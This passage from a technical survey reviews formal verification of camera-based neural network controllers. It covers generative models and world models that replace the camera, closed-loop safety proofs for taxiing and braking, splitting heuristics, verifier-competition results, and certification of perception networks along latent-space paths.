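Forward analysis proved 2,208 of the 6,536 cells safe, refinement 551, symbolic analysis 3 and backward analysis 3,774. The last figure is almost exactly the number of cells in which the car stops without braking, which suggests that the backward proofs rely on the car's natural deceleration and not on the camera. The backward proofs cover all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe at 20 Hz, so those earlier proofs probably showed nothing about the perception network either.

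The advance is clearest in the roughly 2,900 cells where braking determines the outcome, so the controller has to interpret the generated images well enough to brake in time. Akinwande and colleagues proved about 2,760 of these cells safe and found collisions in roughly 150.

Symbolic analysis contributed so little that Akinwande and colleagues plan to investigate why. One possible reason is that unrolling helped the earlier method mainly by avoiding returns to the grid, and the new procedure never returns to it.

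The whole calculation took 1,043 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The 2,669 cells proved earlier needed less than 10 of those hours, and the last 20% of the grid needed about 880. Cai and colleagues report 374 hours for their three-step analysis, but they analysed the 10 Hz version and used a mixture of machines, so the totals are hard to compare. The program computes the new bounds in single precision, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds remain valid despite rounding errors.

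### Colour images and attention layers

The colour version of the benchmark is still only partly solved. Its original generator and perception network both contain attention layers, in which every part of an image can influence how the network processes every other part. These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and verifiers cannot efficiently compute tight bounds on such products.

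At 10 Hz, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe for this version and left 7.8% of the grid inconclusive. The three-step analysis took 3,609 hours, almost ten times as long as for the greyscale networks. At 20 Hz, Akinwande and colleagues found that the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU.

They therefore replaced the generator with a much smaller world model and the perception network with a convolutional one. In 550 hours they verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, the program had not yet analysed 1,822. They estimate that analysing the full grid would take about 3,600 hours.

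This is more than 80% of the grid, but again many of the cells are easy. Backward analysis alone proved 4,216 cells, so the 3,775 cells that need no braking are probably all among the verified ones. If so, the open cells make up more than 60% of the cells where braking matters.

To measure how much harder attention makes verification, Akinwande and colleagues spent 10 hours verifying each of three perception networks, using the same world model and starting from the same block of cells. They verified 120 cells for the convolutional network, 55 for an attention network of similar size, and only 10 for an attention network of the original size, with 1.73 million parameters. This largest network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres on held-out images, compared with 0.38 metres for the other two.

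### Choosing where to split

All these results concern systems with two state variables. Halving a cell along every dimension gives 4 smaller cells in two dimensions but 16 in four, so a program that does this soon exhausts its computing budget. Geng and colleagues looked for a way to choose a single useful direction to split.

To find where the looseness comes from, they first compared the full computed bounds with bounds for the same starting boxes in which only the dynamics introduced error. For the latter, they replaced the limits on the joined generator and controller with the range of commands seen on a dense grid of sample points. The networks accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess width on average, depending on the system. Their share rose from 36% to 62% for boxes that spanned 1% of the initial set in each direction, to 83% to 96% for boxes that spanned 10%. A large box of states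 leads to a wide range of images, and linear bounds on the networks are loose over such a range. Smaller cells therefore help only if the split narrows the range of images.

Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undecided cell. A mixed cell contains both states that satisfy the property and states that violate it, so no bound can decide the whole cell. In a loose cell, all states have the same outcome, but the bounds are too wide to prove it. To tell them apart, the program simulates 1,000 runs and uses the results to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin by which a run from any given state satisfies or violates the property. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, the program treats the cell as mixed and cuts it across the predicted boundary. A wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every verdict comes from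 sound bounds.

For a loose cell, the program tries a cut in each dimension. It simulates one run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the two runs' commands over all time steps. It then cuts in the dimension with the largest total. This method, called action-guided splitting, can pick out variables that a single image does not show.

CartPole, a standard control exercise, shows why this matters. A cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and the property is that the pole leans no more than 12 degrees during 20 steps. The speed of the cart has almost no direct effect on this and does not appear in a still image. It does change where the cart will be in later images, and therefore the later commands. Geng and colleagues gave each splitting rule 800 seconds on an ordinary processor and measured how much of the initial set remained undecided:

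| Rule for choosing the split | Undecided share of CartPole |
|---|---|
| Every dimension | 21.88% |
| Widest dimension | 17.94% |
| Dimension that most changes the predicted outcome | 63.36% |
| Dimension that most changes the current command | 86.11% |
| Action-guided | 8.18% |

The last two rules in this table differ only in how far ahead they look. A rule based only on the current command never splits the cart's speed, whereas the action-guided rule did so in 34% of its splits.

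Higher dimensions remain difficult for the method. On a braking problem with four variables (distance, speed, brake strength and natural deceleration), it left 55.55% undecided, compared with 60.96% for the next best rule. On two problems with two variables, it did about as well as the best alternative. These tests also used a generator without latent variables, so the verifier had to bound only one image for each state.

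Tighter bounds are possible, but they take much longer to compute. On the braking problem, the standard CROWN method produced bounds less than half as wide as those from the faster variant that Geng and colleagues chose. However, it took 98 seconds per box instead of 2, and the splitting procedure examines thousands of boxes.

### Control in continuous time

Fast control loops also cause difficulty for the taxiing aircraft. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues obtained a guarantee for 90% of cells at 1 Hz, but the share fell to 89% at 2 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and zero at 100 Hz. At 100 Hz, the aircraft rolls only 5 centimetres between control steps, while a cell is 17 centimetres wide, so the computed movement is again much larger than the actual movement.

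ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore considered the limiting case, in which the steering responds continuously to the state. Tools for continuous systems work with differential equations and cannot handle equations that contain a large network, so the team replaced the network with their linear formulas, one for each cell, with margins of error. To find the region in which each formula must hold, they simulated runs from the cell and drew an enlarged box around the runs' start and end points. They then used a reachability tool called CORA to compute where the aircraft could go. If any set of states computed along the way extended outside the box, they enlarged the box and started again.

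This gave a guarantee for 84% of the cells. Because the steering is part of the differential equation, the calculation no longer has to return to the grid each time the controller updates.

This guarantee, too, depends on margins that the verifiers mostly could not check, even with a 12-hour time limit for α,β-CROWN. Most of the margins they could check were correct, but the network's output exceeded a few by about 5%. Widening all margins by 10% reduced the guaranteed share only from 84% to 83%, but when the verifiers were run again, about as many margins remained undecided. The 84% is therefore an estimate of what a complete proof might cover.

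### Results from the verifier competition

The unanswered queries from that study are now a benchmark in VNN-COMP. Another benchmark there uses image generators that Cai, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak trained to draw a vehicle at a chosen distance. These "cGAN" queries involve no control loop. Each one joins a generator to a discriminator that also estimates the distance to the vehicle in the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance over a small range of distances and latent values. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 edition contained 21 such queries on eight networks, which had between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and used images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Some of the networks were vision transformers, which use attention.

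The best tools, α,β-CROWN and a new verifier called Vibecheck, can now each decide 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 properties and finding counterexamples to 12. PyRAT decided 19, NeuralSAT 16 and NNV 11. Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second in the overall competition.

Another entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling rather than proof. It evaluates a network at many well-spread points, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the cGAN queries it gave 19 correct answers, as many as PyRAT, but also two wrong ones. Penalties for the wrong answers brought its score down to −110, while PyRAT scored 190.

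In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), PyRAT took between 6 and 23 seconds for each of ten queries of this kind from an earlier version of the benchmark. A closed-loop proof takes much longer because the verifier has to bound the networks again at every time step, for thousands of cells and often for many smaller pieces of each cell.

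## What kind of generator should replace the camera?

A generator should reproduce the variation a camera would record at a given state, but it should also be small and simple enough to bound tightly. Akinwande and colleagues point out that these requirements often conflict, because the additions that let a generator produce more kinds of images usually make it harder to bound.

The closed-loop proofs so far have used cGANs or world models, with or without latent variables. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) instead uses the decoder of a variational autoencoder.

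| Design | Training | Latent variables | Verification so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN (Katz and colleagues, Cai and colleagues) | Against a discriminator | Two or four, with no assigned meaning | Closed loop, except for the colour braking version at 20 Hz |
| Deterministic world model (Geng and colleagues) | Regression, weighted towards what affects the controller | None | Closed loop |
| Stochastic world model (Akinwande and colleagues) | Regression on images with known lighting | The sun's altitude, in the colour braking model | Closed loop |
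| Variational autoencoder (Parameshwaran and Wang) | Rebuilding recorded images | Eight, which must also encode where the vehicle is | Single images only |

The training method affects what the latent variables can represent. Adversarial training needs no latent values for the recorded images, because the discriminator never compares a generated image with a particular recording. But it does not guarantee variety. When Katz and colleagues trained their small network directly against a discriminator, its images showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator produces much the same image whatever latent values it receives. Regression compares each generated image with a recorded one pixel by pixel, so it needs latent values for every recording. Without them, it averages over the differences between recordings.

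### Removing the latent variables

Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables without a physical meaning harm verification. Nobody can say which latent values correspond to real conditions, so the analyst has to allow a wide range, and the verifier bounds many images that the camera would never record. Smaller cells don't solve the problem, because shrinking a cell narrows its range of states but leaves the latent box at full width.

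Their generator therefore takes only the state as input. Three fully connected layers expand two state variables into three coarse 12-by-12 pictures. Three transposed convolutions, which enlarge a picture using learned filters, then produce a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. The layer sizes imply about 31,000 parameters, less than a seventh as many as the distilled taxiing generator has, although the image has 72 times as many pixels.

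Such a small network cannot reproduce every pixel accurately, so Geng and colleagues designed a training loss that favours the pixels that matter to the controller. To find these pixels, they blank out one small patch of a recorded image at a time and measure how much the controller's command changes. They average this change over all the patches that cover a given pixel, then rescale the averages within each image to run from 0 to 1. The result is the pixel's saliency ψ, which determines how heavily its squared error counts:

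w = w_low + (w_high − w_low)ψ

For example, if the two weights were 1 and 10, an error in a patch of sky that doesn't affect the command would count once, and the same error at the most influential pixel would count ten times.

A small error in an influential place can still change the command. The control-consistency loss therefore adds the squared difference between the controller's commands for the generated and the recorded image. The total loss is

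L = L_rec + λL_ctrl

where L_rec is the saliency-weighted image error, L_ctrl is the control-consistency loss, and λ is 0.1.

The control term made the biggest difference on MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Without this term, the decoder's image error was about a twentieth of a cGAN's, but its simulated runs deviated from runs with the original images by 3.05% of the state range, close to the cGAN's 3.52%. Adding the term reduced the deviation to 0.07%. Pixel error alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether a generator can replace the camera in a control loop.

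Too large a λ, however, makes the images less accurate. At λ = 100, the image error was between 2.8 and 10.8 times as large as with no control term, while the commands were hardly more accurate than at λ = 1. Geng and colleagues explain that the decoder then fits the controller instead of the camera. Even with a small λ, an engineer who retrains the controller has to check the decoder again. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this dependence on the controller by fitting their model to the images alone.

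### How much tighter the bounds become

Geng and colleagues compared their decoder with a cGAN that had two latent variables. They ran the same verifier on ten boxes of initial states for each of four simulated systems, and computed a robustness interval for each box. This interval contains every margin by which a run from the box could satisfy or violate the property. An interval entirely above zero proves the property, so a narrower interval is more likely to be conclusive.

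| System | Deviation of runs, cGAN | Deviation of runs, decoder | Width of robustness interval, cGAN | Width of robustness interval, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5.49% | 0.80% | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | 3.52% | 0.07% | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.13% | 0.08% | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking | 5.26% | 4.45% | 1.832 | 0.477 |

The decoder's intervals were 69 times narrower for CartPole and 1.9 to 3.8 times narrower for the other three systems. Verification took a little over half as long.

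The experiment particularly suits a decoder without latent variables. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, and the simulators for the three control exercises draw each image from the state. A latent variable therefore has nothing to represent, and any variety it adds is spurious. The two generators were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the latent variables on image accuracy, though it does show how much harm unnecessary latent variables can do.

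The argument that latent ranges must be wide is less convincing, because Cai and colleagues chose a very narrow latent box for their braking generator. An analyst can choose a narrow box, but they have no good reason to choose one width over another without knowing what the latent variables represent.

### When one image per state is not enough

On a real road, a camera can record many different images at the same distance from the same car, because the light, weather and road surface change. A deterministic decoder produces only one image, which tends towards the average of its training data. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 0.9 at noon and 0.3 at dusk, and each makes up half of the recordings. The value that minimises the squared error is 0.6, so the proof would concern a marking with a brightness that never occurs in the data.

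Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting. One could train a separate decoder for each kind of lighting, but each proof would cover only one lighting condition, and none would cover the conditions in between.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep a latent box but give its dimensions a physical meaning. Their colour braking model has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this box covers every height of the sun in the simulated scene, and a driver or an onboard computer could check whether the sun is within the range.

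The training data come from 240 braking runs in the CARLA simulator, which total 13,056 images. Each run has a new altitude. Since the simulator supplies the altitude for every image, regression can learn its effect without averaging it away. The loss combines the average absolute pixel error with a penalty for low structural similarity. Training takes about 30 seconds on an H100 processor.

The state alone passes through most of the network, which turns it into eight channels, each a grid of 32 by 32 values. The sun's altitude enters only after this, through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a technique that Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, applied to networks that answer questions about images. For each channel h and latent values z, it computes

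FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z, plus a constant, that the network learns. Every position in a channel gets the same scaling and the same shift. If a channel has the value 0.5 on the road and 0.8 on a lane marking, then γ = −0.4 and β = 0 reduce these to 0.3 and 0.48. The scene becomes darker, but the marking stays where it was. According to *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018), these two numbers per channel are enough to strengthen it, remove it or reverse its sign.

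The model applies FiLM to the eight channels, combines them into a colour image, and applies FiLM again to the three colours. Both γ and β are zero when training begins, so the model initially decodes the state alone and learns the effect of the light during training. The layer sizes imply that only 44 of its 28,591 parameters process the sun's altitude.

### Bounding the product

Most layers of this model are easy for a verifier to handle. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each channel by fixed numbers after training. Akinwande and colleagues avoided layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input and so leads to loose bounds.

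The product γ(z)h needs special treatment because both factors can vary. Suppose that γ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and h between 1 and 2. Neither γ + 0.2 nor h − 1 can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out and rearranging gives

γh ≥ γ − 0.2h + 0.2

The right-hand side contains no product of γ and h, so bound propagation can use it. The same argument with the other combinations of limits gives another lower bound and two upper bounds. These four bounds are called the McCormick relaxation.

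The bounds are loosest in the middle of the ranges. At γ = 0 and h = 1.5, the true product is 0, but the bounds allow values from −0.1 to 0.1. The largest error is always a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, here 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. In the eight channels, h depends only on the state, so this error disappears as the cell shrinks, even if the sun's altitude keeps its full range. When the model applies FiLM to the colours, both factors depend on the altitude, so some error remains unless the verifier also splits the range of altitudes.

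### How closely the images match

Akinwande and colleagues tested their models and the earlier GANs on recorded images that they had kept out of their own training data.

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | Root-mean-square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Small world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Large world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
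| Braking, greyscale | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The colour world model scores much higher than the GAN and has less than 1% as many parameters. However, it received the true altitude of the sun for each test image, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the centre of their ranges. The GAN's training images are also unpublished and may show different conditions. In the greyscale scene, neither generator received the sun's altitude, so it cannot explain the gap there, but a difference in training data might.

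The taxiing scores are easier to interpret because all the generators learned from the same dataset. There, the large world model scored better than a GAN of almost exactly the same size, even though the GAN's training included the test images.

This still does not show that the world model reproduces more of the variation at each state, because each generator produced only one taxiing image per state, with its latent variables set to their central values. In this test, a blurred average of the possible images can have a lower pixel error than a sharp image whose centreline dashes are in the wrong place.

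The remaining errors are also large. An error of 0.118 is about 30 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Whether that matters depends on how the controller responds, as the MountainCar result showed.

### What scaling and shifting cannot draw

FiLM also limits the variation the model can represent. At a given state, the eight channels are fixed, so apart from a final step that adjusts each pixel separately, every image is a weighted sum of patterns derived from these channels, plus a shift that is uniform except near the border. The latent variable can change only the weights and the shift.

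This works well when a scene becomes brighter or changes colour. But a low sun also makes shadows longer, and the model cannot directly move a shadow's edge. It can only approximate the movement by changing the balance between patterns, and it has just eight channels to build the whole scene. Raindrops on the lens or a different car ahead would need patterns of their own.

Akinwande and colleagues intended this restriction because it keeps the scene's geometry tied to the state. Feeding the latent variables into earlier layers would allow larger changes, but the verifier would then have to bound more products and pass their errors through more layers. The good scores for changes in the sun's altitude, measured in one simulated town at 32 by 32 pixels, are therefore weak evidence that the same design could represent weather.

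### Lighting that changes at every step

In most of these proofs, the latent variables can change freely at every step. Akinwande and colleagues let the sun's altitude change this way, although they held it constant during each recorded run. The longest run in their analysis lasts 11.9 seconds, and the real sun's altitude changes by at most 0.05 degrees in that time.

The proof remains sound because steady light is one of the sequences it covers, but it also has to cover impossible flicker.

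Whether this makes the result worse depends on the dynamics. Suppose a controller overshoots, so that each step takes the vehicle to the other side of the centreline at half its previous distance, and the lighting adds an error b of up to 0.1 metres in either direction:

x' = −0.5x + b

In steady light with b = 0.1, the vehicle settles 0.067 metres from the centreline. If b changes sign at every step, in time with the overshoot, the vehicle can swing between −0.2 and 0.2 metres. The verifier has to allow for this swing, although it is three times as large as the largest lasting offset in steady light. For a controller that does not overshoot, with x' = 0.5x + b, the vehicle can end up 0.2 metres away even in steady light, and letting b vary does not increase that distance.

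In the braking problem, a low sun might cause the largest perception error at 40 metres and a high sun at 10 metres. The proof has to assume the worst light at each distance, so a cell may remain undecided because of a combination of sun heights that cannot occur in a single run.

An engineer could avoid this by adding the sun's altitude to the state and holding it constant. Each cell would then cover a narrow band of altitudes for the whole run. But even ten bands would increase the braking grid from 10,000 cells to 100,000.

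This solution also requires knowing what a latent variable represents. Some sensor noise changes from one image to the next, so a latent that represents it can vary freely. The taxiing latents are meant to reflect the aircraft's position along the runway, which advances by 5 metres between images, so they should neither vary freely nor stay constant. But neither latent has an assigned meaning, so nobody can specify how it should change. Cai and colleagues suggest video generators as a future direction, but expect these to require faster verification methods.

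### Learning a latent space from driving images

Parameshwaran and Wang's generator takes no state as input. They recorded images and steering commands while CARLA's autopilot drove a car around a single-lane track, then trained a variational autoencoder to compress each 80-by-64-pixel greyscale image into eight latent values. They replaced the usual single bell curve over these values with a mixture of 16, so that different kinds of road view can form separate clusters.

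Parameshwaran and Wang use steering commands to define regions of the latent space. For right turns, for example, they encode images associated with right-hand steering, discard outlying points, and form the convex hull of the rest, which is the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them. They then join the decoder to a steering network and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check that every point in this region leads to right-hand steering.

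Two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, satisfied all five tested properties on ordinary images, and each check took less than a second. For images with altered brightness, checking two of the properties directly on the pixels took roughly ten times as long as checking them in latent space.

They trained further autoencoders for altered brightness and motion blur. With brightness changes of up to 20%, NvidiaNet violated the property that steering should stay between 0.1 and 0.4 for images in that group. ResNet18 satisfied all five properties at 40% but violated two at 50%, including the one for right turns.

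An autoencoder has a practical advantage over a cGAN. Its encoder turns any recorded image into latent values, so an engineer can check directly whether the image falls inside the verified region. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that rebuilding an image changes the steering command only slightly, and aim for a change of about 1%. Geng and colleagues similarly care more about the controller's response than about individual pixels.

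It is less certain what the regions represent. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that every point inside a region represents a right turn because every corner does. This does not follow, because the decoder is nonlinear, so a point halfway between two right-hand bends could decode to a straight road or to a blur that resembles no road. A mixture of separate clusters makes such points more likely, because the convex hull includes the gaps between clusters. Steering right might not be the correct response for some of these points.

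The paper's grouping of images also has a problem. The paper describes the labels as recorded commands, but its formula selects the images for which the steering network itself gives the desired command. If the grouping followed the formula, the proof shows that the network behaves consistently between images for which it already gives the desired command, not that the command was correct for those images.

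Parameshwaran and Wang leave the analysis of a control loop to future work. The dynamics act on the vehicle's position and heading, so the method would first need a way to connect these to the latent values.

### Physically interpretable world models

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, proposed a stricter standard for latent variables. They use "world model" in its broader sense, for a system that encodes an image, predicts how the latent values will change, and decodes the next image. To be physically interpretable, it must have a function v that translates latent values into physical variables, and it must satisfy

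v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Here dyn is the model's prediction and dyn_phys is the real physics. Predicting the next latent values and then translating them must give the same result as translating first and then applying the physics.

Peper and colleagues argue that proofs with uninterpretable latent variables provide no guarantee about the physical world. Interpretable variables show which conditions a proof covers, but the generated images may still be wrong for those conditions. Peper and colleagues describe measuring the gap between a world model and the real world as an open problem.

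They also propose making large images easier to verify by having several small decoders each draw one object or part of the scene, then combining their outputs into a single image. On CartPole, three small decoders had 28% fewer parameters in total than a single large one, and structural similarity fell only from 0.997 to 0.996. On Lunar Lander, a more complex task, the small decoders had 78% fewer parameters, but similarity fell from 0.869 to 0.629.

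Peper and colleagues did not verify either set of decoders. The controller reads the combined image, so a closed-loop proof would still have to bound all the decoders together with the controller.

Physical latent variables also need labels. A simulator can supply the sun's exact altitude or a vehicle's exact position, but real sensors often give only a range. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) therefore trained models using samples from an interval around the true state, together with equations of motion whose constants the models had to learn. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, the learned constants, such as the pole's mass, were close to the true values. They also warn that a predicted image can have low pixel error and high structural similarity while showing the wrong physical state.

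They designed their method for prediction and monitoring and did not use it to verify a controller. It gives physical meaning to quantities such as position and angle, which most generators in closed-loop proofs already take as direct inputs. It puts background movement and anything else outside the equations of motion into a separate group of latent variables with no assigned meaning. Using the method for a proof about lighting would also require labels for the lighting, such as a range for the sun's altitude based on the time of day.

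## What can be certified about a perception network without a control loop?

Like most researchers who join a generator to a second network, Parameshwaran and Wang prove properties of single images. Without a control loop, a proof only has to show that the perception network gives the right output on every image in a generated set. That set might contain one face at every angle between left and right, or one street in every light between noon and dusk. Such a proof cannot show that a vehicle stays on the road, but the verifier analyses each set only once, so it can handle much larger networks than it can in a closed-loop proof.

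### The average of two faces

The simplest generated set is a path between two images. An encoder turns the two images into latent values e₁ and e₂, and a decoder produces an image for every point on the straight line between them. With a well-trained decoder, the path from a face looking left to its mirror image passes through faces looking ahead. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) aims to prove that a network detecting attributes such as baldness gives the same answer along the whole path.

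Ordinary bound propagation works poorly here because it uses convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The decoder turns the straight path in latent space into a curve of images in pixel space. Any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like two half-transparent faces on top of each other.

Suppose a white lane marking moves from left to right across a three-pixel image, which changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and then to (0, 0, 1). Any convex set that contains the first and last images also contains their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two faint markings with nothing between them. The decoder never produces this image, but the verifier still has to prove that the network handles it correctly. Mirman and colleagues point out that even the tightest convex relaxation has this defect. The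 remedy is to cut the path into shorter parts or to use sets that aren't convex.

### Following a segment through the layers

A ReLU layer maps a straight segment to a chain of straight segments, with a corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. ExactLine, an earlier method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, computes the exact set of outputs by following every piece of the chain, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues expect this growth to be especially severe for decoders, because better decoders produce more pieces.

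Their method, ApproxLine, keeps most pieces exact and replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. Each piece has a weight, the share of the original latent segment that maps to it. The weight is therefore the probability that a point chosen uniformly at random from the latent segment maps to that piece.

They illustrate this with images of only two pixels. The decoder has turned the latent segment into a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and its four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier starts with a ReLU. The first pixel changes sign halfway along two of the pieces, so the ReLU splits each of them in half:

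| Piece after the ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

The first five pieces are short and close together. ApproxLine replaces them with the smallest box that contains them all, in which the first pixel ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5. The box's weight is the sum of theirs, 0.6, which means that exactly 60% of the latent segment maps into the box. The positions of the images within the box are lost, but ApproxLine now stores four points instead of seven.

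The last layer converts each point into a score for each of two classes. Every point in the box gets a higher score for the desired class, so the whole 0.6 counts towards the lower bound. The remaining segment includes a point where the desired class scores 2.75 and the other class 3, so its weight doesn't count towards that bound. The classifier therefore picks the desired class for at least 60% of the latent segment. The desired class does score higher at some points on the remaining segment, such as its end at (1, 4.5), so this simple count gives an upper bound of 1. ApproxLine can do better because points are spread evenly along a segment, so it can cut the segment where the two scores are equal and add the exact share on the side where the desired class scores higher.

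A single box around all six pieces would prove nothing here, because it would contain the point with scores 2.75 and 3 and the lower bound would therefore be 0.

### What the face experiments proved

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of celebrities. The decoder had about 74,000 neurons and the attribute detector about 25,000. The distilled taxiing generator and its perception network have only 1,056 neurons in total.

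For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine computed guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the share of the path between the two encodings where the network gave the same verdict on each of 40 attributes. The bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds. The bounds were this close because ApproxLine allowed only about 2% of the points to be merged into boxes.

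Exact analysis often ran out of memory on the same problems. Random sampling often reached the 60-second time limit before its 99.99% confidence interval was equally narrow. Estimating a share near one half that precisely takes about 3.8 million samples. HZono, which uses zonotopes (the convex sets that DeepZ also uses), was the fastest method but could not prove anything.

More precise zonotope methods needed too much memory for the faces, so Mirman and colleagues tested two of them on handwritten digits. One was DeepZono, which uses the DeepZ relaxation from the taxiing study. Neither proved anything on the digits either. The exact method did finish there, taking a little over twice as long as ApproxLine.

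ApproxLine can also give a yes-or-no answer for a whole path. For the path between one face and its mirror image, it proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout. The other eight could not be proved because they really did change somewhere on the path, not because the bounds were too loose. When Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to another face, 30 attributes stayed the same throughout, including "bald" and "young". The prediction "no beard" held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

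These percentages measure distance along a line in latent space, so 83.5% doesn't mean that the detector is right on 83.5% of photographs of men with moustaches. A change in the detector's output may also come from a decoder error, such as generating something that looks like a beard. Mirman and colleagues therefore describe three uses for such a result: testing a detector with a trusted generator, testing a generator with a trusted detector, or, if one trusts neither, checking that the two are consistent.

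Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) presented a revised version of the method, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*. Proving properties of whole paths was still hard. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) report in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that GenProve succeeded on 23.8% of such queries for a network with 64,000 activations.

### Giving the path a meaning

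A path between two encodings is easy to define, but what changes along it may be unclear. Testing a classifier in rain this way requires a second picture of the same street in the rain. Even then, the traffic in the decoded images may change along with the weather. The weather may also change unevenly, with the street dry along most of the path and heavy rain appearing suddenly near the end.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) addresses such problems with GCert, a framework that treats a change to an image as a direction in latent space. GCert can therefore apply the same change to any encoded image without using a second image. The directions should be independent, so that moving along one does not cause the changes that belong to another. They should also be continuous, so that a small latent step causes a small change in the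 image.

GCert then analyses a segment along one direction. Counting the pieces into which the network divides the segment gives a bound on the computation. Each neuron in a layer can switch at most once along a straight segment, so a layer of n neurons cuts it into at most n + 1 pieces, and L layers cut it into at most (n + 1)ᴸ. For a fixed number of layers, this limit is polynomial in the width of the network, but each added layer multiplies it by n + 1. For four layers of 256 neurons the limit is 4.4 billion, although real networks produce far fewer pieces.

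Because this analysis is exact, GCert can offer complete certification of any segment, and a ReLU generator needs no special training for that. Continuity matters for the larger claim that the segment represents every degree of a change, from a dry street to a downpour. If the generator jumps from light rain to heavy rain, the proof is still correct for every image on the segment, but it covers almost no moderate rain.

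Yuan and colleagues encourage continuity with an extra term in the generator's training. This term doesn't guarantee continuity, because training reduces an average over sampled points, and a jump in a small part of the latent space hardly affects that average. Their mathematical argument assumes limits on the generator's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent value. Their experiments check continuity only at sampled points. Continuity therefore remains an assumption supported by tests.

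The exact analysis could provide a stronger check. On each piece of the chain, a ReLU generator changes the image at a constant rate, which can be computed from the piece's end points. In the two-pixel example, the first fifth of the latent segment moves the image by 2.24 units and the second fifth by 0.5. A long piece with a small weight would indicate a jump that sampling might miss. Like the certificate, this check would cover only the segment analyzed.

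### Probabilities over everything a generator can draw

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed judging a classifier on a generator's whole output. They use one generator G_c for each category c and draw its latent values z from a standard bell curve. A classifier C is δ-correct if, for every category,

P(C(G_c(z)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ

Their stricter property, global robustness, also requires the correct answer for every latent point within a distance ε of z:

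P(C(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ within ε of z) ≥ 1 − δ

Fijalkow and Gupta estimate the first probability by sampling, and 10,000 samples give a precision of about one percentage point. Estimating the second also requires a proof for each sample, covering a small region of latent space. In 2019, one such proof took dozens of seconds to a few minutes for a medium-sized network. At a minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week, so they searched for counterexamples instead and usually found one in less than a minute.

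Their tests on handwritten digits show how much the result depends on the generator. Eight classifiers each scored above 99% on the usual test images. They scored between 97.8% and 99.6% on images from a generator trained on ordinary digits, and a further 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points lower on images from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

Fijalkow and Gupta are more optimistic. They trained two generators on separate halves of a larger collection of digits, and the two gave about the same scores. Because both halves came from the same source, the experiment shows only that it matters little which digits from one collection the generator learns from. It doesn't test what happens when the collection lacks some kind of handwriting.

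Some of the generated images were also poor. Five people looked at 100 of them, and four images were either "rubbish" or wrongly identified. To score perfectly on this generator, a classifier would therefore have to assign the intended digit to images that people cannot read.

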